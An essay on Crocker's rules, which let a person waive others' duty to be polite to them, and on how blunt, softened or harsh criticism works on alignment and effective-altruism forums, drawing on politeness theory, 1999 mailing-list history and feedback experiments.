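# Crocker's rules and the dispute over blunt and kind criticism on alignment forums

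## Where is alignment research criticised in public, and what does politeness do there?

A person who declares Crocker's rules frees others from the duty to be polite to them. The custom belongs to the online community that also hosts much of the public discussion of AI alignment, the study of how to make powerful AI systems act in line with human values. Members of the community have argued for years over how to criticise one another's work. Some say politeness hides errors, while others say harshness drives away the people who would have found them. The dispute matters in practice to alignment researchers because they publish much of their work as forum posts, where comments do part of the job that peer review (the vetting of papers by other experts) does in older sciences.

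The people who built the forums intended this. *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, by the Alignment Forum's team, explains that journals and conferences may once have been the best way to spread ideas, but that a forum offers immediate publication, easy sharing and quality ratings from many readers. Machine-learning conferences and academic journals also take some alignment papers, and *Hello World*, the opening post of OpenAI's alignment blog, promises early sketches and notes published to get feedback. Still, the research group Arb went through all the Alignment Forum's posts as well as the academic preprints to compile *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual catalogue of the field.

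### Three forums and their rules

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a site about human rationality, and drew its first readers with a long series of daily essays. He had also co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, and many of those readers became interested in AI safety too. According to the LessWrong FAQ, readers vote each post and comment up or down, meaning roughly "more of this" or "less of this". The resulting score is called karma, and a user's own karma is the sum of what their posts and comments have earned. Votes from high-karma users count for more. Comments also have a separate vote for agreement, so a reader can upvote an objection as worth reading while marking it as wrong. The site automatically limits how often heavily downvoted users can post.

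Users can also moderate comments on their own posts if they have more than 50 karma for a "personal blogpost", or more than 2,000 for a "frontpage" post, the kind that visitors see by default. They may delete a comment, delete a whole thread without trace, or ban a user from one or all of their posts. They must first announce a moderation style, ranging from "Easy Going" through "Norm Enforcing" to "Reign of Terror", under which the author removes anything they find annoying or counterproductive. The site sends deleted text back to its writer, and a user commenting on the FAQ pointed out that a public log records deletions and bans. A critic whose comment is deleted can still write a separate post, but moderators generally keep divisive topics and discussions of the community off the front page, so a post attacking an organisation may reach fewer people than the post it answers.

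The Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team launched in 2018 and still runs, is more restricted than LessWrong. Everything posted there also appears on LessWrong, according to its *Welcome and FAQ*, and users have one account for both. In 2021 only about 50 to 100 members could post without review, and they could also promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum. Working on alignment professionally does not qualify a person for membership. An administrator wrote in the thread *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* that the team accepts almost no applications and prefers to invite people. Everyone else takes part through LessWrong or submits work for review, so a newcomer and a laboratory's senior researcher can have very unequal standing in the same comment section.

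The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and it carries critiques of alignment organisations as well as charities. The EA Forum user manual describes two kinds of vote, one for appreciation and one for agreement, and only the first affects karma. A developer notes under *How to use the Forum* that authors can moderate their own posts, as on LessWrong. The *Guide to norms on the Forum* asks users to encourage others who do something helpful and to assume that they themselves are sometimes wrong.

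In a discussion of weighted votes called *Vote power should scale with karma*, one user said a strong upvote is worth 2 points from a new user and 8 from a high-karma user, and complained that a couple of heavy downvotes can sink a reasonable comment. Another comment defends the weighting as something that helps keep moderation sustainable. Critics on these sites write for readers who vote on their criticism, and some readers' votes count several times as much as others'.

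Some people doubt that forum feedback works well as peer review. The planners of the Alignment Journal, a venue now taking its first papers, wrote in April 2026 that this feedback is "extremely uneven" and that only the most popular work tends to get deep expert scrutiny. Its managing editors, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), add in *An Alignment Journal* that trends and hype can misdirect reviewers' attention. People starting a rival venue have a reason to think so, but forum users have voiced similar doubts. In a thread headed *Review AI Alignment posts*, one commenter thought that comments on the two sites did not engage very well with details, and that typical commenters did not know enough machine learning to judge the details of a technical paper.

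The journal's planners also think that open review makes the exchange less honest, more combative and more defensive, while confidentiality protects reviewers, especially junior ones, from professional reprisal. They concede that confidential review fails to hold lazy reviewers accountable and hides the dispute from readers. These views are the working judgement of people who have run reviews for a conference, not measured findings. Their concern about publicity applies to forum criticism too, since the author, the author's colleagues and the critic's future employers can all read it.

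### What a critic of a research agenda puts at risk

Much of the sharpest criticism concerns research agendas rather than single results. An agenda is a programme of work together with a theory of why it would help make AI systems safe. The Arb catalogue sorted the field into about 70 agendas in 2025, though its *Methodology* acknowledges that the boundaries are loose. Similar methods or aims can hold an agenda together, and so can "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". One agenda, called debate, would have AI systems argue against each other so that people could get trustworthy work out of systems they do not trust. It rests on the idea that true claims are easier to argue for convincingly than false ones.

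The *Pragmatic interpretability* entry in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety (2025) shows how many people's work can depend on a theory of change. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside an AI model. The pragmatic version gives up on explaining the mechanism completely and builds tools for concrete problems, such as detecting a model's hidden goals. The entry names ten people and estimates that the work occupies the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff. If a critic shows that one of those researchers botched an experiment, the researcher can rerun it, but if the theory of change is shown to fail, dozens of people lose the stated reason for their jobs.

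Theory also attracts funding and recruits. Orthogonal, an organisation built around one agenda, used its announcement on the EA Forum to ask readers to study the agenda, consider joining and help fund the work. The 2024 edition of the catalogue, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, aimed in part to show new researchers their options and "the standing critiques", and to show funders what already had money. A critique may therefore reach the people whose decisions keep an agenda going. It is hard to separate such criticism from personal reputation, because reputation affects whose work gets read. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* points out that most people found new papers by following particular researchers and the Alignment Forum. An author who loses standing may therefore also lose readers for later work.

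### What politeness theory predicts

Linguists have a well-developed account of why people avoid saying such things plainly. It starts with the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed in 1975 that people in conversation follow a cooperative principle, by which each tries to move the exchange forward and assumes that the other is doing so. Pinker (2007), in *The evolutionary social psychology of off-record indirect speech acts*, summarises the four maxims that Grice drew from it, which are to say as much as is needed and no more, to be truthful, to be clear and to be relevant. Speakers often break a maxim openly and count on the listener to work out why. In Grice's own example, a reviewer writes that a singer "produced a series of notes" instead of "sang", and readers conclude from the oddly long wording that the singing was bad.

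Grice had little to say about why the critic would bother. The linguists Brown and Levinson (1978), in *Universals in language usage*, traced politeness in unrelated languages to a shared set of principles, and their explanation turns on "face", the public standing a person wants respected in conversation. People want others to approve of them (positive face) and want others not to impose on them (negative face). Criticism damages the first directly, which makes it a face-threatening act. In the theory the weight of a threat is a sum:

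W = D + P + R

Here D is the social distance between the two people, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much the act itself imposes. Speakers become more polite as the threat grows, moving from friendliness to deference and then to hints. They can also say nothing. According to a Hong Kong Polytechnic University page, speakers make that choice before they choose any wording, and a large gap in power is one reason to keep quiet. D, P and R are all high for a junior researcher who doubts a well-known stranger's agenda.

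The single scale has not held up well. Lee and Pinker (2010), in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, asked 114 people how likely a speaker would be to use each of five wordings, from blunt to very indirect, in several awkward situations. When an employee needed help with an analysis, an apologetic but clear request was the most popular choice in all eight versions of the story, which varied the colleague's seniority and familiarity and the size of the favour. But 91 per cent of participants chose a hint for a sexual advance, 86 per cent for a threat and 58 per cent for a bribe. So deference and indirectness serve different purposes, since an apologetic request is still clearly a request, while a hint leaves the hearer to decide whether one was made.

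Lee and Pinker's explanation is that a hint gives the speaker plausible deniability when they do not know what sort of person they are facing. Their model case is a driver who might bribe a police officer. Take some invented figures: the bribe costs $50, the ticket $150 and an arrest for bribery $2,050. If a share q of officers are honest, an open offer costs the driver on average

(1 − q) × 50 + q × 2,050

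while paying the ticket costs 150. The two are equal at q = (150 − 50) / (2,050 − 50) = 0.05, so an open offer pays only where fewer than one officer in twenty is honest. Now suppose a corrupt officer will act once 80 per cent sure that the driver is offering a bribe, while an honest one needs to be 99 per cent sure before making an arrest. A remark pitched between those levels gets the driver off with the first officer and costs only the ordinary ticket with the second. If both officers act at the same level of certainty, hinting is never the best choice.

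A critic who cannot tell whether an author will welcome or resent an objection is in much the same position as the speakers Lee and Pinker describe, though they did not study reviews. A hint works if it is clear enough for a receptive author to understand but not so clear that a resentful one feels entitled to retaliate. It protects the critic and lets the author fix a mistake without publicly conceding that someone else found it.

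Politeness makes a message longer. Lee and Pinker's blunt request for help takes seven words, and their apologetic one takes 37. Ambiguity is the bigger problem. Pinker observes that indirect speakers make the listener do extra work and can seem devious, and that a hint may fail because a listener who would gladly have agreed never notices the request. Onlookers have even more trouble, since they see only the words and don't know the history between the two people, and most forum readers are onlookers. An author may know that a certain commenter's "I wasn't quite sure about section three" means that section three is wrong, but a funder reading the thread a year later probably will not.

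### Bluntness and harshness

Arguments about politeness on the forums often fail to distinguish bluntness from harshness. Bluntness is stating a negative judgement without softening it, whereas harshness is a manner, such as contempt or insult, that hurts the recipient more than the judgement alone would.

Imagine a post whose author has trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, to detect when the model is being deceptive. The author reports 95 per cent accuracy. A reader notices that the test prompts came from the same templates as the training prompts, and might write:

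> Really enjoyed this! I may well be missing something, but I wondered whether the test prompts might be a little similar to the training ones? Could be interesting to try some others at some point.

The same reader could write bluntly:

> The test prompts use the same templates as the training prompts. The probe could score 95 per cent by recognising templates, so this result is not evidence that it detects deception. I would not build on it until you have tested it on prompts that someone else has written.

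Or insultingly:

> Anyone who had sat through one statistics course would have noticed that the test prompts use the training templates. This is amateur work dressed up as safety research, and you are wasting everyone's time.

From the softened comment, the author can tell roughly where the problem is and that the reader is friendly, but not how much the problem matters. The author could reasonably treat the comment as an idea for a follow-up, and another researcher could go on citing the 95 per cent. The phrase "I may well be missing something" belongs in the comment if the reader really is unsure, but it misstates the reader's confidence if it is only a courtesy, and nobody else can tell which it is.

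In the blunt comment, the critic names the flaw, explains why the headline claim does not follow, proposes a test that could prove the critic wrong, and tells other readers what to do in the meantime. The comment will probably sting, partly because learning in public that a result does not hold is unpleasant however a critic phrases it.

The insulting comment also identifies the flaw, so it is more useful to the author than the softened one, but only in that respect. The critic doesn't explain how the flaw affects the result or offer a way to check. Instead, the critic expresses contempt and passes judgment on the author's competence, though one mistake is weak evidence for that judgment. A funder, for instance, might want to know that the critic thinks poorly of the author's work in general, but the critic could have said so plainly and given reasons.

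A critic can also be harsh without being blunt, for example by sneering "What a bold choice of test set" without stating a flaw. But readers do not reliably sort comments by these definitions. Pinker cites an experiment by Dews, Kaplan and Winner (1995) in which people thought better of speakers who criticised sarcastically than of those who criticised directly, and judged the sarcastic speakers less angry and less critical. Readers may therefore find a blunt commenter harsher than a sarcastic one, even when the blunt commenter takes care not to be harsh.

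## What do Crocker's rules permit, and where did they come from?

The usual reference for Crocker's rules is a short page from the website of SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky founded for discussing advanced technology. An editor of LessWrong's wiki saved a copy when the SL4 site seemed to be down. The copy has no byline, but Wikiquote's *Lee Daniel Crocker* attributes the text to Yudkowsky. This is probably right, since the text repeats arguments and phrases from emails he sent in September 1999. Neither page gives a date. In *Radical Honesty*, Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people misread "the careful explanation" of the rules, which suggests that the page existed by then.

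### The clauses of the SL4 text

Once a person declares Crocker's rules, others may "optimize their messages for information" without also trying to be nice. Critics may still choose to be kind. The stated purpose of the permission is to get information across.

The declarer accepts full responsibility for their own mind, and if they are offended, "it's your fault". Anyone may "call you a moron and claim to be doing you a favor". Yudkowsky adds that it really would be a favour, because people are usually too afraid to tell someone they are wrong. But "moron" is a poor example because it is harsh without identifying the mistake, which a blunt criticism like "Your proof fails at step three" would do.

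Two people who have declared the rules should be able to exchange everything relevant as fast as possible, without "paraphrasing or social formatting", though the rules do not depend on this benefit. The first paragraph of the rules ends with a warning not to declare them without the necessary mental discipline.

In the second paragraph, Yudkowsky clarifies that declaring the rules only frees others from worrying about whether they are insulting the declarer. It does not entitle the declarer to insult anybody. In one of the 1999 emails, he wrote that the rules apply to a person's incoming messages, not their outgoing ones.

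People declare Crocker's rules to receive more information, not as a favour to their critics. A critic who is blunt with a declarer therefore does not owe them the same freedom in return.

Crocker's rules are "a discipline, not a privilege". Yudkowsky explained in 1999 that he meant a discipline with skills to learn, like mathematics or bridge-building, rather than willpower. A person can practise it without telling anyone. Declaring it matters only because critics won't speak more freely unless they know they can.

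### Crocker's part in the rules

Lee Daniel Crocker is an American programmer who rewrote the software that runs Wikipedia and co-wrote the specification of the PNG image format. In the late 1990s he belonged to the Extropians, a group of futurists who hoped technology would overcome ageing and death. People on their mailing list were already using the name "Crocker's Rules" by 28 September 1999, when Yudkowsky (1999), in *Crocker's Rules (WAS: Women, fire...)*, wrote that he had "always construed the intent" of the rules as a declaration of personal responsibility. Anyone could say anything to him, and if he took offence, the fault was his. He rejected the idea that the rules let him say anything to others and blame them for taking offence. He then declared himself to be operating under the rules.

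It is hard to tell who invented Crocker's rules. The word "construed" implies that Yudkowsky was interpreting somebody else's idea, but in 2007 he wrote that he had "once suggested a notion called 'Crocker's Rules'". My best guess is that Crocker supplied the attitude and Yudkowsky turned it into a declaration with conditions.

Crocker's own messages from those two days fit that account. Crocker (1999) described a scale of tolerance from 1, where speakers must apologise for the slightest offence, to 10, where listeners must put up with anything. He placed himself at 8 or 9 and society at 4 or 5, and he wanted society to move up. He wrote that listeners had "a positive obligation to be tolerant", though they could always stop listening. He meant this to apply to everybody, so his view is broader than a declaration that individuals may choose to make.

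In practice Crocker was milder. Another subscriber, Hal Finney (1999), recommended a maxim from computer protocol design: be conservative in what you send and liberal in what you accept. Crocker replied that he tried to do exactly this. He agreed that politeness had evolved for good reasons, but added that pain had too, and that people might transcend both. A day later he defended questioning politeness, saying that Extropians questioned every basic assumption of their society.

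LessWrong's wiki entry *Crocker's rules* describes him differently. It says he "emphasized, repeatedly", on Wikipedia and elsewhere, that people could adopt the rules only for themselves, and could not impose them on a forum or use them to exclude anyone. The entry cites no instance of this. In the three 1999 messages, Crocker does not mention opting in, and Yudkowsky is the one who insists on it. Crocker may have said it later on Wikipedia, which started in 2001. The records do confirm that the rules bear his name, that he wrote for Wikipedia early on, and that he wanted listeners to be more tolerant.

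The entry's edit history is another reason for caution. The earliest version preserved on the Alignment Forum, which shares the wiki, describes the rules as "a rationality-enhancing technique". Editors changed this to "social communication protocol" and later added "or etiquette used to reduce emotional impact on debate". They also added the uncited claims about Crocker and a passage, since removed, deriving the maxim "all users are trolls". The first account in the entry's author list is "A legion of trolls", though the history does not show who wrote which sentence. GreaterWrong, another site that displays LessWrong's pages, dates the last edit to October 2020.

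The new wording also changed the meaning. A person can practise a technique alone, which suits the SL4 idea of a discipline, but a protocol or an etiquette is something people share. A reader who stops at the entry's opening sentence could easily take the rules for an agreement, although the SL4 sentences denying reciprocity still appear further down.

### The declaration as a waiver

The wiki's editors also wrote that a declarer "largely gives up the right to complain" about provocation and abuse. Treating the declaration as a waiver of a right makes its limits easier to work out. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld observed that when one person has a claim, another has a duty. If Alice has a claim to courtesy from Bob, then Bob owes her courtesy. Alice can release him from that duty, and Bob is then free to be courteous or not without wronging her.

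Suppose Alice posts a draft and declares Crocker's rules, Bob criticises it, and Eve reads the exchange. Nobody has to be courteous to Alice any more, but she still has to be courteous to Bob, and Bob still has to be courteous to Eve.

Only Alice can make this declaration, because the claim is hers. She cannot make it for a co-author, and the head of a research team cannot make it for junior members. Her declaration applies to everyone who addresses her, including people who dislike the rules. Kathryn Aegis (1999) concluded on the Extropians list that the rules could work only when two parties explicitly agreed to them. Yudkowsky answered that this was exactly what he did not mean, and that anyone could be rude to him whether or not they followed the rules themselves.

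A declarer can narrow the waiver. In a 2018 discussion on the Linux news site LWN, *Too many lords, not enough stewards*, a user named neilbrown imagined a tag by which maintainers of the Linux kernel could accept Crocker's rules on kernel mailing lists. The tag would include a separate promise to be polite, since accepting the rules does not determine how a maintainer will write to others. Yudkowsky also limited what the waiver covers, so a declarer gives up the objection "I am offended; therefore you should not post", but can still object to spam or to messages that do not belong on the list.

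The SL4 text has no provision for withdrawing the declaration. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2007 post proposed a public "Crocker's Flag" that people could unset 20 years later, when they might have changed. If the declaration were only a permission, Alice could end it at any time for future messages. But Yudkowsky also described his declaration as a "unilateral commitment not to be violent" towards people who were rude to him. That is a promise, and Bob may rely on it when he decides to write something he would otherwise have kept to himself. It would be unfair to him if Alice read his comment, withdrew the declaration and then held the comment against him. A fair withdrawal has to be public and apply only to what people write afterwards.

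The same reasoning explains why nobody can impose the rules on a forum. Moderators can stop deleting rude comments, but they cannot give up a member's claim to courtesy on that member's behalf. They could make tolerating rudeness a condition of joining, but that would be a house rule, and someone who accepted it just to get in might have none of the discipline that Crocker's rules require. Yudkowsky told Finney that he would not want people to adopt the rules under peer pressure, because those who were not ready might permanently damage their chances of learning to follow them.

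Dan Fabulich (1999), in *Re: Crocker's Rules vs. Politeness*, thought the idea itself put pressure on people to adopt the rules. He reasoned that if the rules are as good as their advocates believe, everyone ought to follow them, so followers will regard everyone else as lazy or stupid and find it hard to stay civil towards them. Yudkowsky replied that lacking a difficult skill is no more a moral failing than not being an Olympic swimmer, and that he stayed polite to others "to not crash the other protocol". This answers the charge of contempt better than the worry about pressure, because only a day earlier he had hoped that the discipline would spread and "drive out the sick culture of 'manners'". A newcomer to a forum whose founder had held that hope might well feel that not declaring the rules looked like weakness.

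### Hard cases

The LWN users disagreed about whether the rules cover an insult with no information in it, such as a comment that says only "You are a moron." Neilbrown argued that the rules permit people to maximise information, which deliberate offence doesn't do. Farnz replied that a racist who calls a programmer subhuman is sincerely reporting a belief, so the remark passes Neilbrown's test. A third user accepted this and counted it as a success for the rules, since the person who declared them had learned something and could discard whatever was irrelevant. Yudkowsky's emails support both sides. He said anyone could be as rude as they liked, but he spoke of treating rudeness as communication "where it's honest rudeness".

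Separating what Bob should write from what Alice may hold against him mostly resolves the disagreement. Bob misuses the permission when he sends an empty insult. But if Alice kept the right to take offence at insults she judged empty, Bob would again have to worry about how she would take each sentence, and the declaration would be nearly useless. So she has to give up that right entirely. She can still point out that the comment has no content, or stop reading Bob, as neilbrown said he might. The moderators can still delete the comment for other readers' sake.

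Suppose Alice loses her temper and calls Bob an idiot. Her waiver still stands, so Bob did not wrong her by being rude. But she has broken her promise about her own reactions, and because Bob hadn't declared Crocker's rules himself, she still owed him courtesy. She has probably also discouraged other readers with careful objections, who have seen how she treats critics.

It is less clear that someone who has declared Crocker's rules does anything wrong by merely feeling hurt. A user called mjg59 objected on LWN that the rules make a negative reaction the person's own fault, and said "That's not how people work." Neilbrown preferred to call it a responsibility. Just as a maintainer who accepts a patch has to deal with its bugs, whoever wrote them, a declarer has to deal with their own hurt, without anyone assigning blame. Mjg59 correctly pointed out that the SL4 text uses the word "fault".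 Still, neilbrown's version is easier to follow, since people can often stop themselves from retaliating but can rarely decide not to be hurt.

The hardest case for the rules is a bystander who shares the criticized view. In an example from an LWN user called excors, Bob calls Alice a moron for making an argument that Eve silently agrees with. Alice shrugs this off, but Eve feels that the insult applies to her too and stays out of the discussion. Bob may have wronged Eve, because Alice could not waive courtesy on Eve's behalf. Alice's waiver can cover everything Bob writes about her in a private email, but on a public forum it safely covers only remarks that concern her alone. It would cover "You counted these 40 prompts twice", but not "Only a moron would believe this".

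Alice also cannot control Bob's reputation. Yudkowsky noted in 2007 that third parties may consider a critic offensive no matter how firmly the recipient denies being offended, since they may think the recipient is "just being polite".

### The rules as an excuse

Since at least 1999, people have misread the rules as permission for those who adopt them to offend others. Finney objected that year that a follower would be "constantly giving offense to people", although Yudkowsky had described only how he would receive messages. In 2007 Yudkowsky recalled that the idea had been "surprisingly hard to explain", because many people concluded that they could now say offensive things to others. A commenter, Tom Breton, suggested that this was because "If you're offended, it's your fault" resembles the second half of a bully's routine, in which the bully insults someone and then mocks them for being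 unable to handle the truth. People who apply that sentence to themselves accept a burden, whereas a blunt speaker who applies it to a listener is trying to waive the listener's right.

The March 2026 essay *I beg you to follow Crocker's Rules*, by a blogger who goes by lr0, revived the term but partly reversed its meaning, turning a permission to skip politeness into a demand that others skip it. Lr0 correctly describes a person giving others permission to be direct, and denies that the rules excuse cruelty. But lr0 then paraphrases the declaration as "your feelings about how I might receive this are your problem to manage", and calls the rules a "mutual agreement". Lr0 spends most of the essay telling colleagues to stop opening messages with pleasantries and apologies, and admits to thinking less of people who write that way.

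Readers on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, quickly corrected this. Treetalker wrote that the declarer means "quite the opposite" and is saying that their feelings about the message are their own problem, so others should just give them the information. Groby_b wrote that invoking the rules does not entitle anyone to tell other people how to communicate, and that someone upset by a few extra pleasantries may lack the maturity to invoke them. Smaug123 added that the rules concern only how people treat the declarer.

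Another reader, atmavatar, thought the two versions had largely the same effect, because the information gets through whether the sender ignores their fear or the receiver removes the reason for it. But the risk falls on different people. An employee who speaks up despite fearing their manager can still suffer for it if the manager has promised nothing.

The essay also shows how easily people mistake information for padding. In one example, the writer of a message is "not totally sure" but suspects a problem with the caching layer. lr0 replaces this with a flat statement that the layer adds 400 milliseconds to certain requests, and attaches a trace. The new message is better largely because it adds a measurement and evidence, but it leaves out the writer's doubt. Several readers objected, and one restored the doubt with "It looks like". That edit suits the SL4 text better than lr0's version,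 since someone who has declared Crocker's rules and wants information will also want to know how sure the critic is.

### Radical honesty

The misreading makes Crocker's rules sound more like radical honesty, a movement founded by the psychotherapist Brad Blanton, who urges people to tell the complete truth all the time. Yudkowsky called the two practices mirror images. Radical honesty requires speakers to voice opinions to people who never agreed to hear them, while Crocker's rules bind the listener, who can still be tactful and keep secrets. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, even Blanton approves of lying to government officials and to Nazis searching for Anne Frank.

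Yudkowsky suspected that people who had to say everything they thought would become better at deceiving themselves, because they could no longer keep an uncomfortable opinion private. He had adopted the narrower rule of avoiding statements that are literally false.

The wiki draws the same contrast with radical honesty. It recommends tact towards anyone who has not accepted Crocker's rules, citing the maxim about being liberal in what you accept and conservative in what you send. Finney used that maxim in 1999 to argue against the rules, and Yudkowsky replied that it was "pretty much Crocker's Law in a nutshell".

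## Does declaring Crocker's rules bring better criticism?

The SL4 text argues that declaring Crocker's rules ought to bring better criticism, but gives no example. A LessWrong user who was thinking of declaring noticed this and asked for evidence in a thread called *Crocker's Rules: How far to take it?* The user asked whether declarers lose status by looking like pushovers, whether the strain becomes unbearable, and where to find a conversation that the rules had improved or spoiled. The replies were mostly opinions and imagined cases. One sceptic pointed out that people had been declaring the rules for at least ten years and asked how many useful exchanges had happened only because of them, but nobody had a number.

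### Why Alan's friends stay polite

The most detailed case in the thread is a commenter's hypothetical about Alan, who can't work out why his essays get no upvotes. His friends know how hard he worked, so they soften their complaints about his clumsy structure and obscure metaphors so much that he doesn't notice them. Alan begs them to be straight with him and declares Crocker's rules, but they stay polite, which the commenter considered "downright rude".

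Another commenter suggested that the friends might doubt Alan's sincerity, or believe he means it but doubt his self-control. Strangers commenting on his blog would have less to worry about, because they have no friendship to lose.

The declaration does little to settle either doubt, because an author who will resent blunt criticism can make it as easily as one who won't, and may even believe it. One LessWrong writer reported giving feedback to people who got upset despite having invoked the rules. A reader replied that everyone who had ever claimed to be generally unhurtable had turned out to be wrong.

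A little arithmetic shows why friends are harder to persuade than strangers. Suppose a critic gains G from helping Alan if he takes the criticism well and loses L if he resents it. If q is the chance of resentment, speaking up is worthwhile when

(1 − q)G > qL, or q < G / (G + L)

A stranger with as much to gain as to lose will speak if q is below 50 per cent, while a friend with nine times as much to lose as to gain will speak only if it is below 10 per cent. If Alan's declaration lowers everyone's estimate of q from 60 to 40 per cent, the stranger speaks and the friend still doesn't. These figures are invented, but they fit the commenter's point and suggest that a declaration will have the least effect on the people who know the author best.

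Alan's friends may also have complied more than he realises. Participants in the thread compared four reviews of the same essay, ranging from "this is pretty good" with a few tweaks, through a flat statement that the writing is bad and needs a complete rewrite, to pure abuse. The rules allow all four. Someone who promises to stay polite may be ruling out only the abuse, in which case Alan loses nothing. The user who invented Alan proposed a scale from +10, where disapproval is so courteous that it passes for approval, to −10, where the aim is to end the relationship. On this view, someone who declares the rules hopes to move people from about +9 to +3. Since it is easy to come across as three points ruder than intended, a sensible critic might aim no lower than +3. Another user objected that the zero point differs between listeners, so a comment that sounds brisk to one person can be so polite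 to another that they miss the criticism.

Several participants doubted that politeness was preventing much useful criticism. One had found the rules useful for criticism of writing style, but believed LessWrong users already spoke frankly about ideas. Another wrote that most people have nothing useful to say to you, "polite or not". A third had sometimes been about to accuse somebody of bias, paused over how aggressive it would sound, and realised that the accusation was a mistake. A declaration of Crocker's rules would remove that pause, which had improved the user's criticism by preventing some mistaken accusations.

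### What people received when they asked

The blogger Ben Kuhn tried the rules and published the results. His post *I declare Crocker's Rules today* quoted the SL4 text above a feedback form that would stay open for less than a week. Visitors could tell him that his cologne was too strong, his voice was annoying or his worldview was flawed. Kuhn knew that people doubt the promise not to take offence, so he made the form anonymous. He wrote that if he did take offence, it wouldn't be at them in particular.

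In the follow-up, *Crocker's revisited*, Kuhn called the experience "pretty painless" and said he had received a lot of good advice. One visitor's comment made him see that he sometimes failed to acknowledge people he didn't know well. Others called him "vaguely quiet" and too nice, which didn't match his view of himself and which he thought worth looking into. But most comments were entirely positive, like "You're cool!", and had no practical use.

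This surprised Kuhn, since people gain nothing by flattering someone anonymously. He wondered whether readers had taken the post as a veiled request for praise, remembered only a general good impression of him, or wanted to write something without thinking hard. One of them, Peter Hurford, commented that he had sent praise on purpose because he feared the rules would attract only negative remarks and wanted Kuhn to have a less biased sample.

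Kuhn then offered to bake cookies for anyone who emailed him substantial constructive feedback within a week, or to give feedback in return. That was a sensible change, because people withhold criticism partly from fear of offending and partly because working out what is wrong with somebody takes effort, and declaring Crocker's rules doesn't reward that effort.

Kuhn's trial can't separate the effect of the declaration from the effect of anonymity, and other people have used anonymous forms without declaring the rules. The essayist gwern added one to a personal website in 2011 and later reported that its 116 entries had justified the trouble of setting it up, mainly because readers corrected problems and passed on tips. Gwern distinguished corrections, such as reports of a typo or a broken page layout, from criticism, and paraphrased one criticism as saying that something was the worst thing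 on the site and its author should feel bad. So people were willing to be harsh without any declaration.

One EA Forum user reported receiving seven pieces of feedback in about a year through Admonymous, a service that hosts anonymous feedback forms. Most were slightly useful and none was "really really useful". This user had only left a link on social media and a Slack profile, while Kuhn wrote a post with a deadline. How hard a person asks may therefore explain more of the difference than the rules do, though three people's experiences with three different audiences can't settle the question.

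### Earning the critic's belief

If critics doubt the promise, an author can keep it where they can see. The LessWrong writer who described people getting upset after declaring Crocker's rules recommended asking for criticism repeatedly, instead of issuing a standing invitation, and thanking people each time. Readers saw a circular problem in this advice, because critics wait for proof that an author takes criticism well, and the author can't supply any until someone criticises. One way out is to start with something small and move on to more serious criticism if that goes well. Another suggestion was that authors say they will reply later, so that they don't immediately argue or give in.

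A workplace experiment supports sharing past criticism over asking for more. In *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain*, Coutifaris and Grant (2022) studied psychological safety, the feeling that it is safe to speak up in a team. Among chief executives, asking for feedback and openly discussing criticism already received were both associated with higher ratings of safety in the management team. Coutifaris and Grant then randomly assigned leaders to do one or the other. A year later, sharing past criticism had improved psychological safety in the leaders' teams, but asking for feedback had not.

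Declaring Crocker's rules is closer to asking for criticism than to sharing criticism already received, which was the method that worked in the experiment. The experiment is indirect evidence about forums, because it measured how safe people felt, not how good their criticism was, and its leaders had direct power over their teams. Still, an author could easily copy the method by publishing the most damaging objections to an earlier post and what changed as a result.

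Staying calm when insulted may be an even stronger demonstration of openness to criticism. A LessWrong commenter imagined two critics, one who calls the declarer a filthy anteater and has nothing useful to add, and another who has a careful objection and is still deciding whether to post it. The commenter argued that the declarer should not lash out at the first critic because the second is watching, and thoughtful people like the second may have the most valuable things to say. This signal is harder for thin-skinned people to send than the declaration, because they struggle to stay calm when insulted, and a single angry reply can undo it.

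But if an insult goes unanswered, the second critic might also conclude that the thread is an unpleasant place to post. Someone asked whether a person who has declared Crocker's rules could at least tell the first critic how to write a better comment, and guessed that this was fine if done politely and in private. A private reply avoids embarrassing the critic publicly, but onlookers don't see it.

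On LWN, farnz suggested responding to rude reviews in public. If a reviewer insults a programmer and calls the code awful, the programmer should say that this was a bad way to put it, restate the remark as a technical question such as "how did you test this code?", and then answer the question. A clumsy critic learns something, and onlookers see that somebody objected. A commenter who liked the advice added that it is hard to have the presence of mind to follow it in the heat of the moment.

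Neilbrown imagined a tag for kernel maintainers who declare Crocker's rules, promise to be polite themselves, and ask others to tell them when they slip. He called the rules "only half a solution", because they let people speak without fear of a misunderstanding escalating but give no guidance on what to say. He advised contributors who were struggling to get a patch accepted to send it to someone with the tag.

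The promise to be polite makes the waiver more believable because anyone can search the list's archive to check whether a maintainer writes politely, whereas nobody can see whether the maintainer privately resents a critic. The tag might also bring its holders more patches, giving them a reason to protect their reputation. Neilbrown suggested this but had no results to report. Two other LWN users described the community he had led as a maintainer as a happy one, which he had managed without a tag.

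### Trust, and critics who have no time to build it

One user in the rationalists' discussions of frankness argued that permission to be blunt is not enough to elicit some of the most important feedback. Such feedback may be vague, or it may be a feeling, such as "when you do this, I feel stupid". Sharing it makes the critic vulnerable, and the person declaring Crocker's rules has promised to look after only their own feelings. The user concluded that this kind of feedback requires trust, which no declaration can create.

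*Tell Culture*, a LessWrong post that set off a long argument about frankness, has a similar condition. It proposes that people say what is going on in their minds whenever both sides would benefit, and that listeners treat this as information instead of a demand. It warns that the necessary trust "does not develop overnight", but the warning spread less widely than the idea. *Background Reading* (Raemon, 2017) quotes someone in Berkeley who felt as though other people had permanently declared Crocker's rules on their behalf without asking.

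One reply is that strangers on a forum have no time to build trust. A reader who spots an error in a stranger's proof may never speak to the author again, and can point it out without revealing anything personal. The user who made the objection admitted that communication based on trust can be "incredibly slow" at first, and claimed only that it becomes more efficient than Crocker's rules in the long run. So the declaration seems best suited to brief exchanges about checkable mistakes. It is a poor substitute for trust when a colleague wants to say that a research agenda has made no progress in two years and that they dread the weekly meeting.

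A narrower promise, covering a single question, may work better even between people who know each other. *Tell Culture* describes telling people that a question was only a question and that they were free to say no, then adding, "I promise it will be fine." They often stopped looking shifty and said no. This is one person's recollection, but it makes sense, because the listener can test such a promise within seconds.

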